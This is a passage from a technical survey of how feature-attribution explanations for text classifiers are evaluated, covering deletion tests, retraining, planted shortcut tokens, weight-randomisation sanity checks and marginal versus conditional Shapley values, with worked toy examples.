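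For any model, deleting words at random partly checks whether the blanks themselves affect the predictions. It creates as many blanks as ranked deletion, so if blanks alone disrupted the network, both curves would move. It cannot rule out that the network predicts unreliably on the texts left by a good ranking, which have lost nearly all their topic words.

In BERT and other deep networks, a tester can't trace the effect of the blank left by a deleted word. Edin and colleagues replaced words with the model's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word, citing a recommendation by Hase and colleagues. GPT-2 has no mask token, so they used its end-of-text token, which doesn't normally appear in the middle of a sentence.

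Filling the gap with a likely word keeps the text natural but changes what the test measures. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing a feature without regard to the rest of the input and replacing it with values that are probable given the rest. The two methods agree only if the features are independent, but words in a post depend on each other. In a post about a shuttle launch, a likely replacement for "orbit" is "orbit" itself or a similar word. The score would then barely change even if the network depended heavily on "orbit", and the word would appear unimportant.

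### Deletion methods in a deletion test

A test that deletes words favours methods that score words by deleting them. In the invented case, deleting one word at a time gives "telescope" a score of 1.5, "shuttle" 1 and "rocket" 0. Removing the words in that order produces drops of 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5, for an average of 2.83, the highest possible for any order. LRP gets 2.67, although its scores are exactly what each word contributed to the sum. The single-deletion method does better because its scores are the same drops that the first step of the test measures.

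Some recent methods use the deletion test in producing the explanation. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) explains a BERT classifier by comparing its activations on a text with its activations on reference texts that it almost never assigns to the class in question. The method uses 30 references per class, and each reference yields its own set of word scores. It then deletes the highest-scoring words in each set and measures how far the class probability drops. It keeps only the sets whose drop is at least one standard deviation above the mean, and averages them to get the final explanation.

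Han and colleagues also evaluated the result by deletion, removing 10% to 90% of each text in four sentiment datasets. When they deleted the highest-scoring words first, their AOPC was on average 1.30 times that of the best competing method, and they report a 1.34-fold improvement when the lowest-scoring words went first. References from other classes, which their approach uses, worked better than random references or references from the same class. But their method already uses a deletion test to discard its worst performers, so it should do well on another one. Giving every competitor the same filter would show how much of the gain comes from the activity comparison.

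*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) collects explanations from several existing methods, keeps those that do well on ten faithfulness measures, and trains a network to produce similar ones. The method then achieved the best overall result on the same ten measures across 12 tasks. That shows the training worked, but it is not independent evidence that the explanations are right. A test that deletes words differently would be more convincing. For example, if the method scored words by replacing them with blanks, the test could remove them outright.

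### Substitutes

A word can matter without any single deletion revealing it, as "henry" did while "orbit" was still in the post. Edin and colleagues use a toy model with four inputs, all equal to 1, that shows how this affects the area:

$$f(x) = 0.7\,(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \lor x_4).$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or", so each bracket is 1 if at least one of its two inputs is present. Deleting any one of the four inputs therefore leaves the result unchanged, and a method based on single deletions would score them all at zero. Similarly, when two words tie for a filter's highest value, deleting one leaves the max-pooled value unchanged.

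A winner-take-all rule like the one in LRP would credit one input from each pair, say 0.7 for $x_1$ and 0.3 for $x_3$. Deleting these first leaves the output at 1 because $x_2$ and $x_4$ are still present. If $x_2$ and then $x_4$ are deleted next, the four cumulative drops are 0, 0, 0.7 and 1, and the area is 0.425. Shapley values split the credit evenly within each pair, so both inputs in the first pair are deleted before those in the second. This gives cumulative drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, and an area of 0.6.

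According to Edin and colleagues, the possible areas for this model run from 0.325 to 0.6. The winner-take-all explanation therefore scores closer to the worst possible order than to the best, although it correctly names two inputs that together produce the whole output. As a rationale, $x_1$ and $x_3$ have a perfect sufficiency of 0, because they are enough to produce the output, and the worst possible comprehensiveness, also 0, because the model produces the same output without them.

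The large number of filters in the newsgroup networks should reduce this problem, because a word that comes second in one filter may well come first in another and receive credit there. LRP's strong results in the deletion experiments are consistent with this explanation.

A tester could also recompute the scores after every deletion. In the toy model, $x_2$ would receive 0.7 once $x_1$ was deleted, and the area would rise to 0.6. Fifty deletions require fifty backward passes per post, which is little compute for a one-layer network. However, the test would then evaluate explanations of increasingly damaged posts instead of the original post's heatmap, which is the one to be checked.

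### Comparing two models

Deletion scores also depend on how a model spreads its evidence across its inputs. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models that have the same four inputs, all equal to 1. The first has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both models output 1, and each input contributes exactly its weight.

| Linear model | Comprehensiveness with exact scores | Sufficiency with exact scores |
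|---|---|---|
| Evidence spread out | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Evidence concentrated | 0.90 | 0.35 |

For the first model, deleting words from the largest weight down gives drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, which average 0.75. For the second, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, which average 0.90. The second model looks better explained on both measures, although both explanations are perfect.

The effect is large in real classifiers. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest reachable area averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so an area of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first model but poor for the second. They count eleven studies at leading conferences that compared such scores across models, some of which claimed that a new training method made models easier to explain faithfully.

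In 2016, Arras and colleagues left the linear bag-of-words classifier out of their deletion experiments because removing a word from a bag of words differs from zeroing an embedding. The bag-of-words classifier also scales each post's vector of word values to length one, so removing one word and rescaling would increase the values of all the others.

Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each area by the lowest and highest areas that any deletion order could reach for that model and text:

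$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}}-\text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}.$$

Both linear models then score 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency, as they should. In reported experiments with twelve language models and eight explanation methods, normalisation could radically change the results.

Finding the limits takes a lot of computation because the words of a 12-word text can be deleted in 479 million different orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which extends only the most promising partial orders at each step. Keeping five partial orders was enough for their sentiment datasets, but they needed a thousand for news articles. Finding each limit for a 400-word newsgroup post would take about 400,000 runs of the network with five partial orders and about 80 million with a thousand.

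Normalisation makes scores comparable across models, but a method still gets the top score by finding the best deletion order. The winner-take-all explanation of the toy model would therefore score only 0.36.

### Retraining after deletion

One way to deal with unfamiliar text is to retrain the network on it. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) for image classifiers. The tester removes the highest-scoring features from every training and test example, trains a new network on what is left and measures its accuracy. If the features were important, the new network should do worse than one trained after random removal. Because the new network is trained on texts with the same kind of gaps, the test texts should no longer be unlike its training data.

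Substitute words are also a problem when the network is retrained. If the tester masks "orbit" throughout the corpus, the new network can learn to use "spacecraft" instead. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore made the procedure recursive. They mask some of the highest-scoring words, retrain, score the remaining words with the new network, and repeat. They then plot performance against the share of words masked.

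They applied this to four scoring methods on eight datasets, using both RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and recurrent networks with attention. Contrary to the conclusions of earlier evaluations, which methods were faithful depended on the model and the task. LRP's success on the newsgroup network is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on another classifier or even another corpus.

Retraining tests partly measure the data, because each new network can use evidence that the original ignored. Suppose a network recognised space posts by the word "orbit" alone, although twenty other words would have worked as well. A correct explanation would mark only "orbit". A network retrained without that word would reach the same accuracy using the others, so the explanation would look no better than a random choice of words.

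The opposite error is also possible, because a program that never used the network could score very well. It could mark the words most strongly associated with each post's label, and removing those words would badly hurt any retrained network. The recursive version finds substitute words as retrained networks start to use them, but its scores then describe those new networks rather than the original one.

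Deletion can also leak the label. If "orbit" scores highly in sci.space posts but not elsewhere, the tester blanks it there and leaves it in the other groups. Any remaining "orbit" is then evidence against sci.space, which the retrained network can use.

### Training on the deletions beforehand

Another proposal is to prepare the network for deletions before explaining it. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) mask words while fine-tuning a language model for its task, so that masked text resembles its training data. A tester can then delete words from the input of the same model that will be used, without retraining it. Of the nine scoring methods Madsen and colleagues compared, those that themselves use masking became consistently more faithful.

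Masking methods may have improved because the model now gives sensible answers to masked text, which makes their scores more accurate, or because they delete words in the same way as the test. Madsen and colleagues suggest using the test, which takes little compute, to search for the explanation with the highest faithfulness. This search would find words that matter under masking, but the test would no longer be an independent check on the explanation.

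Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend the idea from fine-tuning to a language model's entire training. The report comes from Guide Labs, which built the model, Steerling-8B. For an explanation to be faithful, they require that its scores predict the effect of intervening on the model (agreement) and that the intervention be of a kind used in the model's training (validity). They reject zero vectors and arbitrary masks as unfamiliar inputs. Steerling-8B was trained to reconstruct texts with masked words, so it has learned to treat a mask as an absence of information.

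The newsgroup networks would be easy to train with masks, by blanking random words in each training post. However, this would not necessarily prepare them for every masked text. If training hides each word with a probability of one half, ten particular topic words are all hidden together in only about one text in a thousand, whereas a deletion test that removes the top ten words hides all ten every time. Training with masks also does not help someone judge an existing classifier, because it produces a different one.

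### Criteria that rank explanations in opposite orders

Reasonable criteria for evaluating explanations can disagree even when nothing is wrong with the deletions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a four-feature model and three explanations of the same output. The model's score is 20 when all features are present, and removing a feature never raises it. They compare comprehensiveness and sufficiency, each computed from the two top-scoring features, with infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in score, computed here by deleting one feature at a time.

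| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The bold figures mark the best result under each criterion, and each explanation is best on one. The first explanation's values exactly equal the loss from deleting each feature alone. But its top two features alone produce a score of only 1, so it has the worst sufficiency. Deleting features 3 and 4 together lowers the score by 19, although deleting them separately lowers it by only 2 and 1, so the third explanation is best on comprehensiveness.

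Guo and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Shanklin and colleagues' counterexample, although the two seem to conflict. The theorem shows that a single explanation can be the best under all ten of Guo and colleagues' measures. Its proof assumes that some explanation's scores, added up over any set of features, rank the sets in the same order as the effects of deleting them. No such explanation exists for Shanklin and colleagues' model. Deleting feature 1 lowers the model's output by 12 and deleting feature 3 lowers it by 2, so feature 1 needs the higher score. But deleting features 1 and 2 lowers it by 14, while deleting 3 and 2 lowers it by 15, so feature 3 needs the higher score.

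Max-pooling alone can break the same assumption. In the invented post, deleting "telescope" lowers the classifier's score by 1.5 and deleting "shuttle" lowers it by 1, so "telescope" should rank higher. If "rocket" is deleted along with each word, the drops are 1.5 and 3, so "shuttle" should rank higher. Whenever words compete for a filter like this, no single list of word scores can predict the order of all deletions, and there is no guarantee of finding an explanation that does best on every measure.

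Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is not enough. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but highlighting words leaves it unclear whether the claim is that the prediction depends on those words or that they are enough to produce it. They argue that the use of the explanation should determine which claim to test. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must give the principal reasons and describe factors the lender actually scored.

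The right test for a newsgroup heatmap also depends on how it will be used. Comprehensiveness suits someone who wants to reword a misfiled post. A moderator who reads only the highlighted words should check sufficiency, because those words need to be enough for the network to reach its decision. A researcher who plans to use the size of each score to predict the effect of an edit should compare predicted with actual changes, using the kinds of edits they intend to make.

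## Testing scores where the right answer is known

Known-answer tests are meant to provide an independent record of which words the network used, which deletion tests lack. Researchers have joined sentences from posts with different labels, explained models simple enough to read directly, planted artificial words that give away the label, and scrambled a network's weights to see whether the explanation changes. Each design assumes something about the model, and if that assumption is wrong, a correct explanation can fail the test.

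### Sentences from ten posts

Poerner and colleagues built hybrid documents by splitting the newsgroup test posts into sentences, shuffling them and joining them ten at a time. A network then classified each hybrid. An explanation method scored a hit if its top word for the predicted group came from a post in that group. If the network chose sci.space, for example, the top word had to come from a sentence posted to sci.space. The test needs no human annotators and, unlike deletion, leaves every sentence intact.

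Poerner and colleagues removed headers, footers and quotations from the posts, then trained a convolutional network with 150 filters, each five words wide. It classified 70.5% of ordinary test posts correctly. They also trained several recurrent networks on the same posts, including a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reached 73.0%.

| Method | Hits on the convolutional network | Hits on the LSTM |
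|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE, fitted to class probabilities | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| LIMSSE, fitted to class scores | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| LRP | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Gradient times input | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Gradient norm | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Random word | 0.21 | 0.22 |

With about 3,000 hybrids per network, the standard error of each figure is less than one percentage point. A random word scores about 0.2 because sentences from the predicted group make up about a fifth of the words in an average hybrid.

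On the convolutional network, gradient times input computes each word's exact contribution to the class score. Yet its top word came from the wrong group in 11% of the hybrids. The explanation was still correct in those hybrids, because the largest contribution came from a sentence in another group. For instance, "orbit" is also the anatomical name for the eye socket, so a sentence from sci.med could supply the strongest evidence for sci.space. A correct account of the contributions should therefore score about 0.89 on this network. LIMSSE's score of 0.90 does not make it more accurate, and a method that scored 1.00 would have to misreport the largest contribution in some hybrids.

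Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that their ground truth is imperfect, but argue that it still allows comparisons between methods. This holds only if the exceptions affect all methods equally. A program that marked the words most typical of the predicted group, without using the network's weights, would probably score very well. A surname from the right post also counts as a hit here, although it counted as a miss against the human word lists.

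They also discarded 14% to 20% of the newsgroup hybrids because the predicted group matched none of the ten sentences. No method could have scored a hit on these. But in these hybrids the network assembled its decision from evidence in unexpected places, which is when someone would most want an explanation. Joining the sentences causes a smaller problem. At each of the nine joins, a five-word filter has four positions where it covers words from both sides, so the network can respond to a phrase that nobody wrote.

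The results also depend on the number of classes. Yelp reviews have only two, positive and negative. On hybrids of these reviews, the gradient norm scored 0.68 on the convolutional network, compared with 0.66 for a random word. The gradient norm has no sign, so it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, and a hybrid review usually contains plenty of evidence for both classes. Deleting one word at a time scored 0.61, worse than chance, perhaps because a hybrid often contains several words of praise, and when one is deleted the others still support the same class.

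The convolutional results are a poor guide to other networks, including the LSTM. The two networks were about equally accurate on the same posts, but the gradient norm's score fell from 0.79 on the convolutional network to 0.25 on the LSTM, barely above chance, and gradient times input fell to 0.59. Poerner and colleagues had expected integrated gradients to fix this because they assumed the LSTM's curved functions had flattened out, but it scored only 0.60.

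A second test in the same paper reversed the ranking of the top methods. Recurrent networks read the beginning of a sentence and predicted whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. An explanation was counted as correct if it scored the subject highest. On the LSTM, LRP did so 86% of the time and LIMSSE 67%, about the same as always choosing the last word before the verb (66%). LIMSSE's short samples can't show how a subject affects a verb much later in the sentence.

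### Models simple enough to read

The right answer is also known when the model being explained is simple enough to inspect. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regression models and decision trees on 1,600 book reviews and, separately, on 1,600 DVD reviews. They limited the models to at most ten words per review, so they could list the words behind each prediction. LIME, which also selected ten words per review, recovered on average more than 90% of the words the model had used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

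Recall is a lenient measure when the explanation lists ten words. If a prediction used four words, LIME could list those four along with six irrelevant ones and still have perfect recall. Recall also ignores the sign and size of the scores. Logistic regression is an especially easy case because it converts a weighted sum to a probability, and LIME fits a weighted sum.

The decision trees are a harder test than logistic regression because changing a single word often had no effect. A greedy method, which removes the most influential word at each step, did much worse on the trees for this reason. Max-pooling similarly hides the effect of "henry" when "orbit" is present, so LIME's success on the trees is some evidence that it can handle words that substitute for each other. But the trees ignore word order, and each prediction uses at most ten words. A class score in CNN2 can draw on hundreds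 of two-word phrases, so even a perfect choice of ten words could not recover everything the network used.

For the newsgroup networks, the better test treats the network itself as the readable model. Someone could run LIME or a sampled Shapley method on CNN1 and compare the results with the exact Shapley values, which require only sorting each filter's values. The comparison would check the size and sign of every score.

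Ribeiro and colleagues also devised a test for models that people can't interpret directly, including a random forest whose input was the average word2vec embedding of a review. They labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. A simulated user then had to reach the same judgement from the explanation alone. LIME did best on every model, but the test favoured it in the same way that a deletion test favours deletion methods.

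### Planting a word that gives away the label

A tester can check whether a method would expose a shortcut by adding one to the data. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), using two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They copied randomly chosen texts, inserted one of two invented tokens at a random position in each copy, and set the label to match the token, regardless of the text's content. The copies made each dataset 20% larger.

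They then checked that the model used the token by testing on texts that all contained a token. A model trained on the mixed data had to classify nearly all of them correctly, and the lowest accuracy was 99.7%. A model of the same design trained only on the original data had to perform at chance, and it got 50%, so the model trained on the mixed data must have relied on the token.

Two further shortcuts used a pair of tokens. In the first, one token indicated the label only if a second, context token was also present. In the second, the order of the two tokens determined the label. The tokens could be up to 50 positions apart. Bastings and colleagues also inserted single tokens from these pairs into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so one token alone was not a reliable clue.

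They measured precision, the share of planted tokens among the top-scoring words, looking at one word for the single token and two for the pairs. These are results for the longer film reviews, which come from IMDB:

| Method | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
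| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

All four methods found a single token in the LSTM, but none reliably found both tokens of a pair. On BERT, the gradient norm was clearly best at finding pairs. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry values directly past a layer, make its gradients less noisy.

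Small choices in the calculation mattered as much as the choice of method. The gradient norm found BERT's single token 99% of the time, while the mean of the same gradients found it 41% of the time. Integrated gradients improved from 0.59 to 0.99 on that token when the baseline changed from zeros to BERT's mask token, but using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made almost no difference.

These rankings conflict with the one from the hybrid documents. The gradient norm was close to chance on the newsgroup LSTM but perfect on the LSTM with a single planted token in IMDB reviews. A token that determines the label by itself is much easier to find than ordinary topical evidence. It also always supports the predicted class, so ignoring signs does not lower a method's score. For convolutional networks, LRP outperformed squared gradients in two kinds of test, the deletion experiments of Arras and colleagues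 and the newsgroup hybrids. Bastings and colleagues did not test a convolutional network, and their results for BERT are a reason not to assume the same order for transformers.

### Planted words in a max-pooling network

Even a method that traced a one-layer convolutional network's computation exactly would have trouble with the pairs. Such a network can use three filters to raise a score only when two distant words both occur. Suppose filter A outputs 1 for a marker word, filter B outputs 1 for a context word, and filter C outputs 1.1 for the marker and 1 for the context word. The class weights are 1 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C. With both words present, the score is 1 + 1 − 1.1 = 0.9. With the marker alone it is −0.1, and with the context word alone it is 0.

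| Word | Exact trace, or LRP | Fall in score if deleted | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Context word | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The trace gives the marker a negative score because the marker had the highest activation in filter C, which counts against the class. In a long post, other words would outrank the marker and LRP would get a precision of 0.5, even though its scores correctly reflect what the network added up. The planted-word test measures whether the prediction depends on a word, and deletion and Shapley values come closer to measuring that here.

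The network could not learn the ordered pair unless both tokens fit within one filter's width. Max-pooling discards positions, so both orders produce the same pooled values apart from accidental effects of neighbouring words. The accuracy check would reveal this failure as a score of about 50% on the texts with planted pairs.

Newly invented tokens would not work on the 2016 networks either, because those networks represent all unknown words as zeros. The tester would have to plant rare words that have embeddings, or let the embeddings change during training.

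### Making sure the model needs the planted feature

A model may ignore a planted feature if something else predicts the label equally well. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this problem in an earlier test that used pictures of dogs and birds, where the background matched the label perfectly. The test counted only the background as a correct explanation, but a model that Zhou and colleagues trained on those pictures could classify them accurately from the animal alone, the background alone, or both.

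Their solution is to weaken the original evidence first. With two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, and then plant a feature that matches the new label. A model that doesn't use the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\,1-r).$$

If $r$ is 0.5, the original content doesn't help predict the label, so a model that clearly beats chance on a large test set must be using the planted feature. A tester could do the same with newsgroups by giving each post a random group label and planting a different word for each group. A network would then have to use the planted words to score well above the 5% accuracy expected by chance.

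A model can also use the absence of a feature. If the tester plants a word only in positive reviews, the model can recognise a negative review because the word is missing. A heatmap can't show this, since there is no word to colour. In the one-layer network, the evidence would be in the class constant, which the trace does not assign to any word. Planting a different word in each class reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the network could still learn only one of the words.

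On text, Zhou and colleagues tested attention weights, which some networks compute to set how much each word counts in an average. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, changed every article to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, and trained a network that reached over 97% accuracy. Because the labels were random, the network must have relied on the articles, yet they received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

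One training run is not enough, because results can vary widely between runs. In one variant, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. Over eleven runs, those articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, although every network was over 97% accurate. Bastings and colleagues report results from a single run of each model, so some of the differences in their tables might disappear if the models were retrained.

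Zhou and colleagues tested LIME and Shapley values only on images. Shapley values did best, assigning 69% of the relevance to the altered regions, which covered 40% of the image on average. A correct explanation would have assigned them close to 100%. The researchers recommend that developers test an explanation method on models that are guaranteed to use a known feature before relying on it for the real model.

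*AttributionLab* (2023) gives the tester even more control over the right answer by making the test environment fully synthetic, but this also makes the test model less like the one that needs explaining. The paper concedes that its settings may look primitive beside real datasets and networks, but presents them as a laboratory for examining methods before people use them.

### False alarms and unknown shortcuts

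A method could pass a planted-word test by highlighting anything unusual, whether or not the model uses it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, checked for this on images. They trained models on X-rays and dog photographs in which one class carried a signal (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). To test whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and measured what share moved to the class with the signal. They called a model spurious if more than 85% moved and normal if fewer than 10% did.

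They then explained both kinds of model on images with the tag. A score near 1 meant that the heatmap closely matched one that highlighted only the tag. On the dog photographs, the gradient heatmaps scored 0.71 for the spurious model and 0.76 for the normal one. The heatmaps therefore highlighted the tag at least as strongly for the normal model, which ignored it.

Bastings and colleagues trained the models needed for a similar test on text, but they used the models without a shortcut only to check accuracy. A tester could insert the planted word into posts for a newsgroup network that had never learned it, and see whether the word still scored near the top. LRP should do well on this test, because it gives a score of 0 to a word that contributes nothing.

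A tester who plants a shortcut also knows what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without a warning about possible shortcuts, people did not conclusively reject the models that had learned shortcuts, whichever explanation they received. With a warning, only the group given TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on concepts the user names, rejected them. That group's median rating was 2, compared with 3 for people given gradient heatmaps.

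*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes comparing explanations from models with and without the shortcut. Someone checking a single newsgroup classifier would have no shortcut-free model to compare it with, and would need some idea of what the shortcut was to build one.

### Scrambling the weights

The fourth kind of test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, which should change an explanation of its computation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of image networks layer by layer, starting with the output layer, and compared each new heatmap with the original. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared their heatmaps with those from normally trained networks.

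Plain gradients changed substantially when layers were given random weights. Guided BackProp, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmap however many layers were random. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a trained model. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the bird in one photograph remained recognisable after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the scores changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

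The same can happen in the newsgroup network for a legitimate reason. In the post "henry wrote about sickness in orbit", suppose randomising the final layer changes filter A's weight for sci.space from 1 to −0.5 and filter B's from −0.5 to 1. LRP's score for "orbit" goes from 3 to −1.5 and its score for "sickness" from −1 to 2, while "henry" stays at 0. Both "orbit" and "sickness" still have nonzero scores because the filters still select them. A heatmap of absolute values would correctly look much the same, since half the network is unchanged. To judge the test, someone has to know how much the explanation should change, and the test does not provide that information.

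Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that integrated gradients did respond to randomisation on text. For a BERT classifier of short film reviews, the median similarity between explanations before and after randomisation was close to zero. In an image, each score includes the brightness of a pixel, so the outline of the picture survives randomisation. In text, the program adds up hundreds of embedding numbers for each word, and positive and negative terms tend to cancel. The averages cover only ten texts, but they show that the image results don't automatically carry over to text.

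Whether Guided BackProp passes the check also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided BackProp both passed, so the check did not favor either method.

Researchers still use the check, sometimes to support claims it can't establish. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising its image model's weights greatly changed the heatmaps, and takes this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. But a method that turned the weights into random noise would also pass, because it would produce a different heatmap for every set of weights. A program that looked up typical words for whichever newsgroup the network predicted would usually pass too, because randomising the weights usually changes the prediction.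 If the explained class were held fixed, the program would fail because its output would stay the same, but the random noise method would still pass.

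## Telling features that drive a decision from features that correlate with it

A feature drives a decision if changing it, with the rest of the post held fixed, would change the model's output. A correlated feature occurs together with a label or a prediction, whether or not the model uses it. In the linear newsgroup classifier, "henry" is both. But a model can also give no weight to a word that predicts the label perfectly, or depend on a word that has no correlation with the label. The words typical of a newsgroup are mostly the same words a network uses to recognise it, so a program that just looks up typical words can do well on several of these tests. To tell driving features from correlated ones, we need cases where the two differ.

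### A perfect predictor that the model ignores

Suppose half the posts in a collection from two newsgroups contain the words "Posting" and "Host", which come from a header line naming the machine that sent the post. The two words always occur together, and only in posts from the first group. A model outputs 1 if "Posting" is present and 0 otherwise. It does not use "Host", although "Host" would predict the label just as well.

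For a post with both words, the output is 1, and the average output over all posts is 1/2. An explanation that starts from the average therefore has 1/2 to divide between the words. Shapley values do this by averaging what each word adds over both orders in which the words can become known. To compute them, we need the expected output when only some words are known, and there are two ways to fill in the rest:

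$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big], \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The conditional version averages only over posts that agree with the known words $S$. If "Host" is present, "Posting" must be present too, so the expected output is 1. The marginal version draws the unknown words $\bar S$ from the whole collection, whatever the known words are. "Posting" is then present half the time even when "Host" is present, so the expected output is 1/2.

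| Words known to be present | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "Posting" | 1 | 1 |
| "Host" | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, whichever word comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds 0, so each word gets 1/4. In the marginal version, "Posting" adds 1/2 in either order and "Host" adds nothing, so "Posting" gets 1/2 and "Host" gets 0.

### True to the model or true to the data

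The calculation comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, where the two inputs are unnamed. They argue that only the marginal version is right, because the properties of an object in the world are distinct from the values somebody enters into a program. Every real post with "Host" also has "Posting", but anyone can type in a post with only one of them and still get an output. The inputs cause that output regardless of how they came about. To find out what one input does, we should therefore set it by hand and let the others vary as they usually do, which is what the marginal version computes.

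Shapley values give 0 to a player who never changes the outcome. Janzing and colleagues point out that this condition applies to the game, not the model. The conditional result is consistent with it because, in the conditional game, learning that "Host" is present changes the outcome by raising the expected output from 1/2 to 1. A nonzero conditional value is therefore no evidence that the model uses the word.

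The dispute matters in practice because it affects SHAP, the software that made Shapley values popular. SHAP's theory uses the conditional version, but the software used the marginal one as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal version is the correct one, and they wrote partly to stop others from "improving" the approximation.

The main objection to the marginal version is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. Suppose a second model gives the same outputs as the first on every real post, but outputs 11 for a post with "Posting" and without "Host". For a post with both words, the marginal values are then 3 for "Posting" and −2.5 for "Host". These values describe the program correctly, since deleting "Host" would raise the output from 1 to 11, but no real post would trigger that behaviour.

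The conditional values for this second model are still 1/4 and 1/4, because they depend only on the outputs for real posts. A model that reads "Host" and ignores "Posting" would have the same values. So conditional values cannot distinguish between models that agree on all real posts, even if the models use different words to decide.

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, define feature attribution so that a score is valid only if the data's distribution supports it, which rules out made-up inputs. Their method compares how common a feature's value is among examples the classifier put in the predicted class with how common it is among all the others. If we use plain frequencies in place of their density estimates, "Posting" and "Host" both get the highest possible score, 1. Once the predictions are recorded, the method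 doesn't need to run the classifier again, and it also works with true labels in place of predictions. Li and Ting list this as an advantage, and it is one for someone without access to the classifier, but it also means that the scores cannot show which of two words that always occur together the classifier uses.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. One of their experiments uses a model that predicts whether borrowers will default on a loan. When they set each applicant's top-ranked features to the population average, one after another, the predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly how much the score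 changes when the feature is set to its average. The experiment still supports their argument, because a refused applicant wants to know what would change this bank's decision.

In their other experiment, Chen and colleagues considered a researcher who wants to learn about biology rather than about a model. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then trained a linear model that tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because those values also give credit to genes that the model had dropped. Marginal values did about as well when applied to a different linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional values took six hours to compute. A researcher who wants to share credit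 among correlated features can therefore choose a model that does so, and keep the explanation true to that model.

Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values could also reveal a model that depends on a sensitive feature indirectly, through stand-ins. They trained a model to predict mortality from four features of 25,535 people and left out body mass index, but it still received credit when they used conditional values. They add that simpler correlation analysis can find stand-ins too.

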